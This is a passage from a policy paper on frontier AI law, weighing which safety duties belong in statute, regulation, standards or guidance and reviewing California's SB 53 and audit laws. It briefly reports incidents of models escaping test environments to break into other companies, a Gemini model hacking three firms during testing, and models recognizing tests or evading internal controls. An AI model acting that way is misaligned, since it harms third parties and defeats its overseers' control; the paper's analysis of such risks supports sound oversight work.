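At 10 megabytes a second, copying a terabyte of model weights takes about 28 hours, which gives the security team a good chance to notice. If a later model has the same capabilities with only 100 gigabytes of weights, copying them takes less than three hours. The duty to limit outgoing data would still make sense, but the permitted rate would have to change.

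Attackers also have better tools than they did in 2024. *Trust but Verify* notes that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. RAND defines its levels by the people, time and money behind an operation, and AI agents can replace some of each. If agents do much of the work of ten professionals, a lone criminal can attempt an operation that used to take a group. A company whose defenses have not changed could then fall from the third level to the second. A rule that names "criminal groups" will therefore probably become outdated sooner than one requiring protection against attackers who use the best tools available to them.

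The least familiar change is that the model may itself be inside the company's defenses, because developers give AI agents access to code, computers and internal documents for research and engineering. SB 53 requires the largest developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers "by internal or external parties". This wording fits theft and sabotage, but it fits less well the case of the models that left OpenAI's test environment to attack another company and entered Hugging Face's systems. The law separately covers the risks of internal use, including models that get around oversight, but lets each company decide what to do about them. In its request to California, OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not circumvent internal controls.

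Several lasting controls need adapting for agents:

- **Access.** Giving each account only the access its task requires is still a sound rule. Someone has to check the permissions again when a more capable model takes over the account.
- **Vetting.** A company can check an employee's background before hiring. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a set of behavioral tests, and the results describe only one model.
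- **Logging.** Records must show which agent acted and on whose instructions. GovAI wants more reliable ways of attributing actions to particular agents, and rules on which data developers must preserve.
- **Response plans.** Responders need to be able to stop an agent and withdraw its access, including when many copies are running at once.

According to Hoefer, three US agencies published voluntary practices in October 2026 on how to prepare for and respond to incidents during the training of advanced models. Agencies can revise such practices as they learn from new incidents, without changing the duty to have a response plan.

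### Named responsibility and internal audit

Governance review is meant to ensure that a company makes risky decisions deliberately and that someone can later find out how it made them. A law can require a named senior person to approve each release and record the reasons. It can also require an internal audit team, separate from the people who build and sell the model, to check whether the company followed its own safety framework and report problems to the board. A new model doesn't affect any of these arrangements.

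The trigger for the review is less reliable. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The models in the Hugging Face case were still undergoing internal tests. A company could review every release and every extensive internal use on time and still have an incident before the first review. The duty to test "before release" has the same weakness, and moving both duties to the first substantial use of a model would reduce it.

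A named person also needs timely information. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). Such a process can last for many model generations, but staff will need new examples of what to report. An employee trained to look for harmful answers might not recognize that an agent's odd network traffic is a safety problem.

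### Whistleblower channels

SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, with monthly updates on the investigation. It also protects those employees if they report concerns to the attorney general or a federal authority. The internal channel would work the same way if a developer replaced its models with a new generation. The rules on who may use it, and for what, are less robust to such a change because they depend on definitions elsewhere in the law.

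According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their disclosure must concern either a violation of the law's transparency duties or a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Suppose an engineer notices that a test environment has an unintended route to the internet. If the likely result is a break-in at another company, with no deaths and much less than $1 billion in damage, the disclosure might meet neither condition. In that case, because the law's definitions are narrow, the state would not receive a report from the company and this law would not protect the engineer.

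California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of law, whatever technology is involved. This makes it more durable, but it may not help when a dangerous practice is legal.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility further, including one that removed contractors. The omission matters because outsiders run some of the tests in which models misbehave. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside lab, and Google waited nearly two months to tell the public. The November 2026 recommendations would protect contractors and former employees, whose need for protection does not depend on the model.

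### Outside audits that expire

An outside auditor can check claims that a company would otherwise judge for itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is the most detailed proposal for such audits. Independent experts would use secure access to non-public information to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to compare developers' practices with relevant standards. The audit would cover risks from misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, poor information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

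Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because even an unreleased model can cause harm. An auditor who tested only the public version of a model might overlook a more capable one that employees were already using. The auditor would therefore need to see internal systems, computing hardware and decision records, and to interview staff.

The proposal describes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can provide. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this level the best of current practice and recommend it for frontier AI generally. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It gives auditors more internal access and relies less on the company's own statements. The third and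 fourth levels are not yet feasible. The fourth would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

These levels describe the quality of the evidence, so they still apply to a new model. But a new model may make a level harder to reach. For example, if models increasingly recognize tests, an auditor will need more access to achieve the same confidence as before.

For a legal drafter, the most useful part of the proposal is how it handles findings that go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose listing the assumptions behind each finding and having the finding expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, in depth at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger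 an extra review. Software would continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as a model's API settings.

Suppose an auditor finds that only 40 people and no AI agents can access a company's model weights. The finding might hold through three model releases. If the company then gives an agent access, the finding lapses that day, even if the next annual audit is ten months away. A one-year certificate would still be valid on paper.

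Such a system needs enough independent auditors to keep up. METR's second review of Anthropic's risk report appeared 113 days after the date it assessed. The Institute for Security and Technology sees a related problem in a proposed federal framework that would let developers release a model if the government's evaluator missed its deadline. The evaluation would restrain developers only if the evaluator had the staff and tools to finish on time.

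Auditors also depend on the companies they examine. METR staffer Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that they can keep working, according to the Lost Coast Outpost. California's expert panel suggested that state officials might assign auditors instead of letting companies choose them. Brundage and colleagues propose rules to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people moving between auditors and industry, and a separate body to supervise the auditors. These measures would work the same way for any model, but they would not improve a poor test.

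### Judgments that still need fresh evidence

A governance review combines lasting procedures with judgments about a particular model. The next table separates them.

| Judgment in a release review | Evidence | What a new model makes necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Did the responsible person decide and record the reasons? | Minutes and signed decisions | The same check on new records |
| Is the model capable enough to need stronger safeguards? | Capability evaluations | Re-running the tests, or redesigning them if they are saturated |
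| Do the safeguards work? | Attacks on the complete system | Re-testing with current attack methods |
| Would monitoring detect misbehavior? | Tests of visible reasoning and of probes | Refitting the probes and measuring again how far the reasoning can be trusted |
| Is the security strong enough? | Attempted break-ins and an estimate of what attackers can now do | Revising the estimate and some of the settings |
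| Which internal systems may the model use? | Its behavior in tests and limited internal use | Collecting the evidence again before extending access |

Only the first judgment can rely entirely on ordinary company records, because a careful committee with the right members and complete minutes can still approve a dangerous model if the tests are poor. METR's first review of Anthropic relied mainly on the models' limited abilities, and that reason would not hold for a more capable model, however good the company's procedures were.

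A law can make this dependence visible by requiring each review to list the model version, tests and safeguards its conclusion depends on. When one of these changes, the company knows which conclusions to revisit.

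## Choosing what goes into statute, regulation, standards or guidance

One reason to keep a detail out of a statute is that it will soon go out of date. Such a detail may still belong in binding law if companies would ignore anything weaker. Legislators may also know too little to get a detail right, in which case it may belong with an agency even if it would last for decades.

### Eight questions about a requirement

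*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for weighing such reasons. It places every requirement on a spectrum from principles to rules. A principle, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves drivers to work out what it means on a given road, while a rule, such as a limit of 70 miles per hour, prescribes the behavior. For frontier AI, the principle might be that systems must be safe and secure, and the rule might require developers to follow a particular test protocol.

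Four questions set the most detail that a requirement should contain:

- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear what behavior would reduce it?
- How important is legal certainty?
- How well do the companies' incentives match the aim of the law?

Four more help to decide whether the legislature, a regulator or a standard-setting body should write the detail:

- How much expertise and information does each of them have?
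- How often will the requirement need updating, and how hard is that?
- How well do each body's own incentives match the aim?
- Can the bodies higher up oversee the ones below?

How often the rules need updating is only one of eight considerations, and relying on it alone can lead to choosing the wrong body to write them. A committee that revises its texts every few months is a poor choice if the companies it writes for dominate it. A regulator can have skewed incentives too. If it cares only about avoiding accidents and ignores the harm to innovation, Schuett and colleagues would leave more of the detail to a standard-setting body.

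The questions about detail also show a limit of the staleness formula, which assumes that each new version of a rule is sound when it takes effect. If nobody knows what behavior would reduce a risk, an agency that revises its rule every month will just replace one guess with another. In that case, Schuett and colleagues prefer a principle at every level, including voluntary standards.

### Verdicts on nine practices

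They then applied the questions to nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023. They call their framework "a rather coarse tool" and are unsure of many of the exact positions.

| Practice | How specific a requirement should be | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Abstract, but at least as specific as the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024 | Experts disagree about which protections suit which abilities |
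| Capability evaluations and simulated attacks | Abstract, even in standards | The best way to draw out an ability differs between models, and developers know their own models best |
| Reporting to government and others | Quite specific | Governments know roughly what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
| Security | In the middle | National security experts know a great deal about attackers, but less about attacks peculiar to AI |
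| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws in models | Software companies have well-tested reward programs; some model flaws have no known fix |
| Marking AI-generated material | Rather specific | Other fields have standards that AI developers could adapt |
| Research on AI risks | Mostly abstract | Experts disagree about priorities |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Abstract, even in standards | The best techniques keep changing |
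| Controls on training data | Abstract | The range of risks that data can cause is unclear |

The results are similar to the usual sorting, but the reasons are different. Schuett and colleagues would make reporting duties specific because governments know what information they need and companies might otherwise withhold it, but neither reason implies that the wording will last.

Knowing which facts to request about an existing model is much easier than describing an accident that hasn't happened yet. This difference became important in 2026, when California's precise definition of a reportable incident failed within seven months. The conclusion about reporting therefore holds up well for deadlines, recipients and contents, but less well for the event that triggers a report.

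Schuett and colleagues' view on misuse has held up better. They thought that even a standard should state an objective, such as a certain resistance to jailbreaks, and leave the technique to the developer. Anthropic rebuilt its screening system within a year, which supports that choice.

Their general advice is to begin with principles, watch closely how developers apply them, and build up regulators' expertise quickly. They expect the law to become more detailed as best practices emerge. American nuclear regulation went the other way, starting with detailed rules. From the 1990s the regulator moved toward principles because the rules were burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island. But nuclear regulators started with more expertise than the industry because the military had developed the technology, an advantage AI regulators don't have.

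### Seven assumptions after the events of 2026

Schuett and colleagues state the assumptions behind their advice and say that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if some of those assumptions are wrong.

| Assumption | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Mostly holds, though some dangers are now well documented |
| Many safety practices are still new | Holds for evaluations, less so for basic security |
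| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Holds |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Has more evidence behind it |
| Regulators have limited expertise and information | Somewhat strained |
| Regulators can judge company practices better than they can write detailed rules | Strained |
| Developers can handle regulatory uncertainty | Strained |

Some of the evidence on incentives comes from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments in the previous two years. Schuett and colleagues think that misaligned incentives call for close oversight, but they are unsure whether such incentives favor rules over principles. Companies can interpret a principle to suit themselves, but they can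 also comply with the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

Governments have gained some expertise. The UK AI Security Institute can build simulated networks that challenge the strongest models and can find jailbreaks in every system it tests. Experts also move between government and industry. Three people who worked on the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* have since taken new jobs, one at the California office that receives incident reports, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.

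Now that models recognize tests more often, the assumption that regulators can judge companies' practices looks less safe. METR specializes in such work, yet even its second review of Anthropic's risk report appeared months after the date it assessed. A new state agency would probably be slower. An approach based on principles therefore needs more staff and better access to models than it seemed to need in 2024. Detailed rules are no more attractive as a result, because writing a testing rule takes much the same knowledge as judging a test.

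Uncertainty about the rules caused the most visible trouble. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. According to The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, the restriction on Claude Fable at first applied only to non-Americans, and Anthropic decided it could comply only by blocking everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the ban on June 30, after Anthropic adjusted its protections.

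Schuett and colleagues had argued that frontier developers are rich enough to cope with uncertainty, and in a narrow sense they were right, since Anthropic and OpenAI both released major new models within about three months. But Anthropic's customers lost access to a product, and nobody had claimed that they could cope as easily. The episode is an extreme case because there were no published criteria. An open principle in a statute, with a regulator that explains its decisions, would leave companies and their customers much less uncertain.

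### When it pays to fix a rule in advance

Legal economists have a way to estimate whether a detailed rule is worth the effort of writing. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, with standards, whose content a court or official settles afterwards. A standard in this sense is an open principle such as "take reasonable care", not a technical standard of the kind ISO publishes.

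A rule costs more to write, because someone has to find the right answer in advance. A principle costs more to use, because every company has to work out what it means, and an official or judge has to do so again in a dispute. The rule is therefore cheaper overall if people use it often enough:

number of uses > extra cost of writing the rule / saving per use

Suppose a detailed testing rule costs $3 million more to research and write than a principle, and saves $100,000 each time a developer applies it. The rule recovers that extra cost after 30 uses. Five developers that each release six models a year would reach 30 uses in a year. If the test goes out of date after six months, they will have used it only 15 times and recovered half the extra cost. A speed limit can recover its cost more easily because it applies to millions of trips a day.

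The same calculation favors fixing a reporting deadline in advance. Choosing between 48 and 72 hours takes little research, and with a fixed number, companies don't each have to pay lawyers to interpret "promptly". Kaplow also points out that people follow the law more closely when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

The result changes as the industry grows. If a law comes to cover hundreds of models, as some projections of training compute suggest, developers will use each rule more often, and a detailed rule may become worth writing even if it will not last long. Schuett and colleagues also expect frontier AI law to become more detailed, though for a different reason.

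Kaplow separates the timing of a decision from its complexity. Lawmakers can fix a simple rule in advance, or state an open principle and let courts develop an elaborate test later. A drafter who fears that a long list of tests will go out of date can therefore put a short, exact duty in the statute.

The calculation above includes only the costs of writing and using the law. A saving of $100,000 per use hardly matters if misjudging a single model could lead to many deaths.

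### Publishing first, and checking what companies publish

Several proposals differ on what belongs in statute, regulation, standards or guidance. The least demanding of the binding ones starts with a transparency law, which requires a company to publish its safety framework and follow it. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

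The strength of this position is that legislators don't need to know what a good framework contains. When a developer improves its methods, it revises its own framework without any change to the statute. The approach also has political support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, which now appear in the laws of three states and in bills elsewhere.

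Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid prescriptive rules for now, because regulatory systems are hard to change once established. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act, which Congress passed in 1992 to deal with home taping. The personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. They recommend that governments start recruiting experts and setting up secure testing now, since this takes years. They would have governments spend almost without limit on this work, because the cost falls on taxpayers and hardly slows innovation.

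Some would rely even more on the companies. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes a voluntary agreement between the White House and several leading developers as a path toward self-regulation, but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. Voluntary agreements are easy to update, but companies can abandon them just as easily.

*Trust but Verify* describes an evidence dilemma for policymakers, in which acting early may entrench ineffective policies and waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. California's SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by generating evidence. Under this "trust but verify" approach, companies design their own risk management but must disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies have a role in verifying their claims. The strongest argument for the approach is that even an imperfect first law can supply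 the information needed to write a better one.

A rule that relies on checking needs someone able to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology found a related weakness in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, which lists obligations that must be met in order but doesn't state their prerequisites. The evaluations, comparable reports and outside audits all need groundwork first. A legislature that enacts every step at once may create duties that nobody can yet carry out properly.

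### Firm rules from a public authority

ARI objects that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. If a company publishes a weak framework and follows it, a transparency law provides little basis for acting against it. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a federal system in which a regulator sets minimum standards and government examiners check compliance.

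The proposal is firm about who decides, yet it leaves most technical detail out of the statute. Congress would list five areas of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber abilities
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control

The regulator could add areas but not remove any. It would revise the minimum standards on a fixed cycle, and review the compute threshold as it becomes a worse measure of ability. Developers would also report every quarter on how much of their own research they have automated with AI, because rapid automation could make models improve too fast for any revision cycle to keep up. For this reporting duty, the statute would set only broad categories and leave the measurement rules and deadlines to the agency.

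For dangers that arise between revisions, senior officials could order a developer to stop work, hold back a model or recall one. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, so a judge would soon look at the evidence. Developers did not have this protection in June 2026.

One part of the plan could make outdated rules harder to remove. ARI wants to prevent standards from falling below a level already set, so that companies can't backslide. Regulators could relax technical requirements as safety science advances, provided the public's margin of safety doesn't shrink. To replace one safeguard with a very different one, a regulator would have to show that the new one kept the margin at least as large. That could be difficult with today's tests, and a cautious agency might keep a useless requirement to avoid having to make the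 case.

### Duties on companies, and supervisors with discretion

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large AI developers instead of particular models. Financial and insurance law already regulates companies, because risky products in those industries change quickly. The approach also covers dangers that no model test would reveal, such as an employee sabotaging internal systems or leaking research secrets.

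The case against thresholds based on models is partly that the numbers go out of date, but also that they can miss capable models. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The same month OpenAI introduced o1, which improves its answers by computing for longer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming and would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill.

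An agency could update the threshold, but it would first have to decide what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to include failed training runs, the computation used to produce artificial training data, and learning that continues after release. A cheap model that a covered model helped design is another difficult case. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be covered in one state and exempt in another. Updating the threshold often doesn't help much if what it measures is a poor guide to danger.

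Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what the companies would have to do. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier, so the law would affect few organizations, but it would still need to specify what each duty requires. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, adds that managing risks in the industries that apply AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models. For example, requiring a hospital to keep its computers patched protects it whichever model is used in an attack.

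The remaining position relies more on people than on written rules. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article published by GovAI, argues for supervisors who have the power to obtain information and considerable discretion over how to act on it. They can respond to a new model the week they learn of it, without amending a rule. ARI wants a similar role for its examiners, modeled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks, and Schuett and colleagues suggest that some regulators might work in the developers' offices.

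The GovAI article accepts that such officials hold real power, sometimes with limited accountability. It therefore supports supervision only if no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could work. It concludes that frontier AI meets these conditions. The third is the hardest to be sure of, because a government must hire and keep people whom AI companies also want.

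The American government's restrictions on models in June 2026 are an example of discretion without a legal framework. The Economist wrote that the government seemed to "make up rules on the fly". Supervisors working under a statute would at least have a defined purpose, and companies could challenge them for exceeding their powers.

None of these proposals would write test tasks into a statute. They disagree mainly about who decides whether a company's safety work is good enough. Bailey would begin with public scrutiny of the company's own commitments, the Carnegie report with verification, and ARI with a binding government decision. A drafter could divide the detail between statute and other instruments in the same way under all three proposals, but would still have to choose who decides.

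### Objections to sorting by durability

Putting the lasting parts of a safeguard into statute could produce a law full of duties that stay current but hardly protect anyone. A duty to name a responsible officer will still apply after every current model is retired, but it won't stop a model from helping someone make a weapon. By contrast, classifiers need constant work, but they stopped most attacks in Anthropic's 2025 test.

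A requirement's durability helps to decide whether it goes into statute, regulation, standards or guidance, but it shouldn't decide whether the law includes it. That choice should depend on how much harm the requirement prevents over its whole life. For example, if a requirement reduces expected harm by 40% when it is current, does nothing when it is outdated, and is outdated half the time, it reduces expected harm by 20% on average. That is four times as much as a permanent duty that achieves 5%.

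Moving details into guidance raises a different worry, which is that companies may ignore it. This is a serious cost, and drafters can estimate when it outweighs the benefit of faster revision. Take a detail that lasts six months. With the illustrative lags used earlier, it would be current 40% of the time in a regulation and 86% of the time in guidance. If 95% of developers obey the regulation, it works as intended in 38% of cases:

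0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38

Guidance does as well as the regulation if 44% of developers follow it, since 0.44 × 0.86 is also about 0.38, and better if more do. With fewer than ten developers, though, an average can mislead, because a developer that ignores the guidance may have the most dangerous model.

Companies take guidance more seriously when it explains a duty that a regulator can enforce. A developer then needs a good reason to depart from it, whereas no enforceable duty supports guidance on a voluntary commitment. An advantage of guidance is that developers can use a better method when it becomes outdated without breaking the law.

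Critics complain that the committees that write technical standards are slow and dominated by industry. Schuett and colleagues accept that both can be true, especially when many participants have to reach consensus. In the European Union, a company that follows a standard from an officially appointed body can be presumed to comply with the law, so a weak standard from an industry-dominated committee could protect a careless developer.

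A regulator can limit the damage by keeping the power to decide whether following a standard counts as compliance. It can also use standards only for matters that change slowly, such as the format of activity logs or the handling of ordinary software flaws. Public standard-setters, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, depend less on industry votes. For urgent changes, a regulator with its own technical staff will usually be better suited than a standard-setter to write the rules.

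Open-ended duties are also hard to enforce, as the EU's experience in 2026 illustrates. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, by the legal research institute LawAI, OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason. It recommends interpreting the duty in light of its purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

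Vague wording does the most damage when it determines whether a regulator hears about an event at all. If a company privately decides that an event wasn't "serious", there is no record for anyone to question. Vagueness is less harmful in a duty to keep risks acceptable if the developer must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough. Officials may disagree with the argument, and disputes will be expensive, but officials will at least know about the issue and can challenge it. Drafters should therefore define reporting triggers most precisely and can be more flexible about the quality of the safety work.

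### An order for the questions

A drafter can combine these considerations by asking five questions about each part of a requirement, in this order:

1. Does it reduce harm? The drafter should be able to explain how, either directly or by making another part work. If not, the part should be left out, however long it would last.
2. How long will it last? The swap test and the time needed for revision give a rough answer. A part that will probably outlast several revisions can go into statute.
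3. Can someone check compliance? If officials would need information or access they don't have, the law has to provide it. Otherwise the part will mainly burden the honest companies.
4. Who can revise it soonest? The choice is limited to bodies that understand the subject, have suitable incentives and answer to someone. The fastest of these should usually write the detail.
5. What would an error cost? The drafter should consider a part that is too weak, one that is too strict, and one that stops developers from using a better method.

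Where a requirement belongs can depend on which mistake would do more harm. If leaving a gap could lead to many deaths, even a short-lived requirement may need to be binding, in which case it should go into a regulation that an agency can amend quickly. If the main danger is locking in a poor method, guidance is safer even if some companies won't follow it.

If a legislature wanted developers to screen requests for help with biological weapons, it could use the questions to divide the six parts of the requirement roughly as follows.

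| Part | What decides the matter | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: keep the public from getting serious help with such weapons | It will outlast any model and guides everyone who writes the detail | Statute |
| Coverage: developers above a certain size | The criteria can last, but the amounts drift | Criteria in statute, amounts in regulation |
| Duty: prevent such help, and test the protection before the first substantial use | It reduces harm directly and doesn't depend on one design | Statute |
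| Method: the type of classifier | Engineers may replace it within a year, and a mandate could block the replacement | Guidance, as an example |
| Pass mark: how much resistance to attack is enough | It depends on the attackers, and errors are costly in both directions | Regulation |
| Evidence: attacks tried, hours spent, time taken to repair weaknesses | Officials can check it, and comparable reports help them do so | Contents in regulation, format in a technical standard |

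The pass mark is the most difficult part to place. Setting it too low may let someone get help that the law was meant to prevent, while setting it too high may lead developers to block legitimate work. For a company that handles 100 million requests a day, raising the refusal rate from 0.05% to 0.4% would mean 350,000 more refusals daily, many of them to students, doctors and vaccine researchers. An agency that sees the test results and complaints can adjust the mark in either direction, whereas legislators would have to amend the statute. Until the agency has enough evidence to choose a number, it can judge each developer's safety case individually and publish its reasons, which will give the next developer some idea of what is expected.

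## How California, New York, Illinois and the European Union divide the work

Under the five questions, the pass mark for a rule on biological weapons belongs in regulation, where an agency could adjust it. None of the four frontier AI laws in this section puts it there. California, New York and Illinois let each developer choose its own pass mark, as does the European Union's code of practice, with more conditions. The laws differ more in who can update the parts that go out of date, and how soon.

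### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer identifies dangerous abilities, what it does about them and how it uses outside evaluators. The statute sets no standard for how well the framework must address these subjects. But if a developer violates its own framework, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

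| Part | Where it stands | Who can revise it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: managing catastrophic risk | Statute | Legislature | Usually the January after a bill passes |
| Coverage: amounts of compute and revenue | Statute | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | As above; the first advice is due by January 1, 2027 |
| Duty: publish a framework, follow it, report incidents | Statute | Legislature | Usually the January after a bill passes |
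| Method: tests and safeguards | Framework | Developer | At any time |
| Pass mark: how much danger is acceptable | Framework | Developer | At any time |
| Evidence: reports to the public and the state | Headings in statute, most of the content up to the developer | Legislature for the headings, developer for the content | The January after a bill passes, or with each new report |

A developer can therefore change by itself the parts that a new model is most likely to disrupt. The law requires a framework review only once a year, and at the recent pace of one Opus release every 71 days, Anthropic would release about five Opus models between reviews. Each framework must also explain what would trigger an earlier update, but the developer chooses the triggers.

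A developer can use the same freedom to weaken its framework. Suppose a company has promised not to release any model that raises novices' success at a dangerous task by more than 10 percentage points, and its next model raises it by 15. The company could change the limit to 20, which the statute does not prohibit, and release the model. It would have to summarize its risk assessment at release and publish the new limit with a justification within 30 days.

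The developer also decides when it has modified a model enough to require a new public report. Its framework must describe how it makes that decision, so outsiders can at least compare the company's practice with its stated method. Large developers must send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose.

The definition of a reportable incident, which the legislature fixed in statute, failed in SB 53's first eleven months in force. Less is known about the parts left to developers. The state's first summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are due in January 2027, as is the first advice on definitions. *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail that frameworks need among the choices California still has to make. It is too early to tell whether the duty to publish frameworks makes them safer or just adds to their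 length.

### The rulemaking power that California dropped

An earlier version of SB 53, from July 2025, would have allowed the attorney general to redefine "large developer" through regulation by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If the attorney general did nothing, the bill's compute threshold would have stayed in force.

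If the attorney general found that smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, could also create a catastrophic risk, the bill required a report to the legislature. Only a new statute could bring those companies under the law. CSIS describes this procedure as much slower than the EU's, but more democratic.

The draft permitted the attorney general to write regulations on one definition. The enacted law instead requires the Department of Technology to report every year on three. The final text is stricter in that the report is mandatory, but the department can only recommend changes to the definitions, not make them. The factors it must weigh are nearly the same as in the draft. They include whether a developer can find out before training a model that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

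A threshold that the department recommends in January 2027 could take effect in January 2028. The attorney general might not have been much faster, because a California agency has up to a year to finish a regulation after formally proposing it. The larger difference is that the legislature can ignore the department's recommendation, whereas the attorney general could have adopted a new definition without a legislative vote.

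SB 53 contains one rulemaking power, over incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document. After that, failing to follow it violates California law, even if the document is nonbinding guidance. If the federal requirements become too weak, the office must withdraw the designation.

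The arrangement lets California adopt a newer federal reporting rule without amending its statute. But the federal rule need not require a report to California, so a developer could comply fully without informing the state's emergency office.

### Verifiers and auditors under SB 813 and AB 1405

California added two laws on outside AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organization" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Both laws assign the work to the state's Government Operations Agency.

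| Part | Where it stands | Who can revise it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies as a verification organization | Minimum considerations in SB 813, criteria from the agency | Legislature for the considerations, agency for the criteria | The agency must review its criteria "regularly", with no set interval |
| Tests and measures used | The organization's application to the agency | The organization | It reports on its methods every year |
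| Registration and conduct of auditors | AB 1405, with any regulations the agency adopts | Legislature, or agency for the regulations | The January after a bill passes, or up to a year after the agency proposes a regulation |
| Whether to hire a verification organization | The developer's choice | Developer | At any time |

SB 813 leaves the details that go out of date fastest to organizations that can change them quickly. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an organization applying for the status proposes its own benchmarks and methods. If a hacking test becomes too easy, the organization can replace it without waiting for the agency to write a new rule. The agency can suspend or end the status of an organization that doesn't follow appropriate standards, has conflicts of interest or lets its cybersecurity lapse. Developers may pay for the work at market rates, but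 payment can't depend on the result.

The weakness, in the last row of the table, is that SB 813 expressly doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organizations. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary, flexible framework. The law does give developers a modest incentive to be audited, because a court hearing a claim for harm may consider an audit done to an identified standard, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

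The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier draft that went further. Under that draft, a seven-member commission would have written two sets of standards for AI systems, one for minimum compliance with state law and a stricter one for best practice, and reviewed them at least once a year. By September the legislature had dropped the commission and both sets of standards, and had replaced the yearly review with a "regular" one.

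Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed even the reduced version, arguing that California was creating its own audit regime while national and international standards were still developing. The objection is reasonable, since a company might have to prepare for several different audits. SB 813 partly addresses it by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to accept reports that companies have prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. Waiting for international standards would also have had a drawback, as the EU's experience with high-risk systems shows.

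On September 18 Governor of California Gavin Newsom brought the agency's deadlines forward in Executive Order N-9-26:

| Task | Deadline in statute | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and procedures for verification organizations | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Auditor registry | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |

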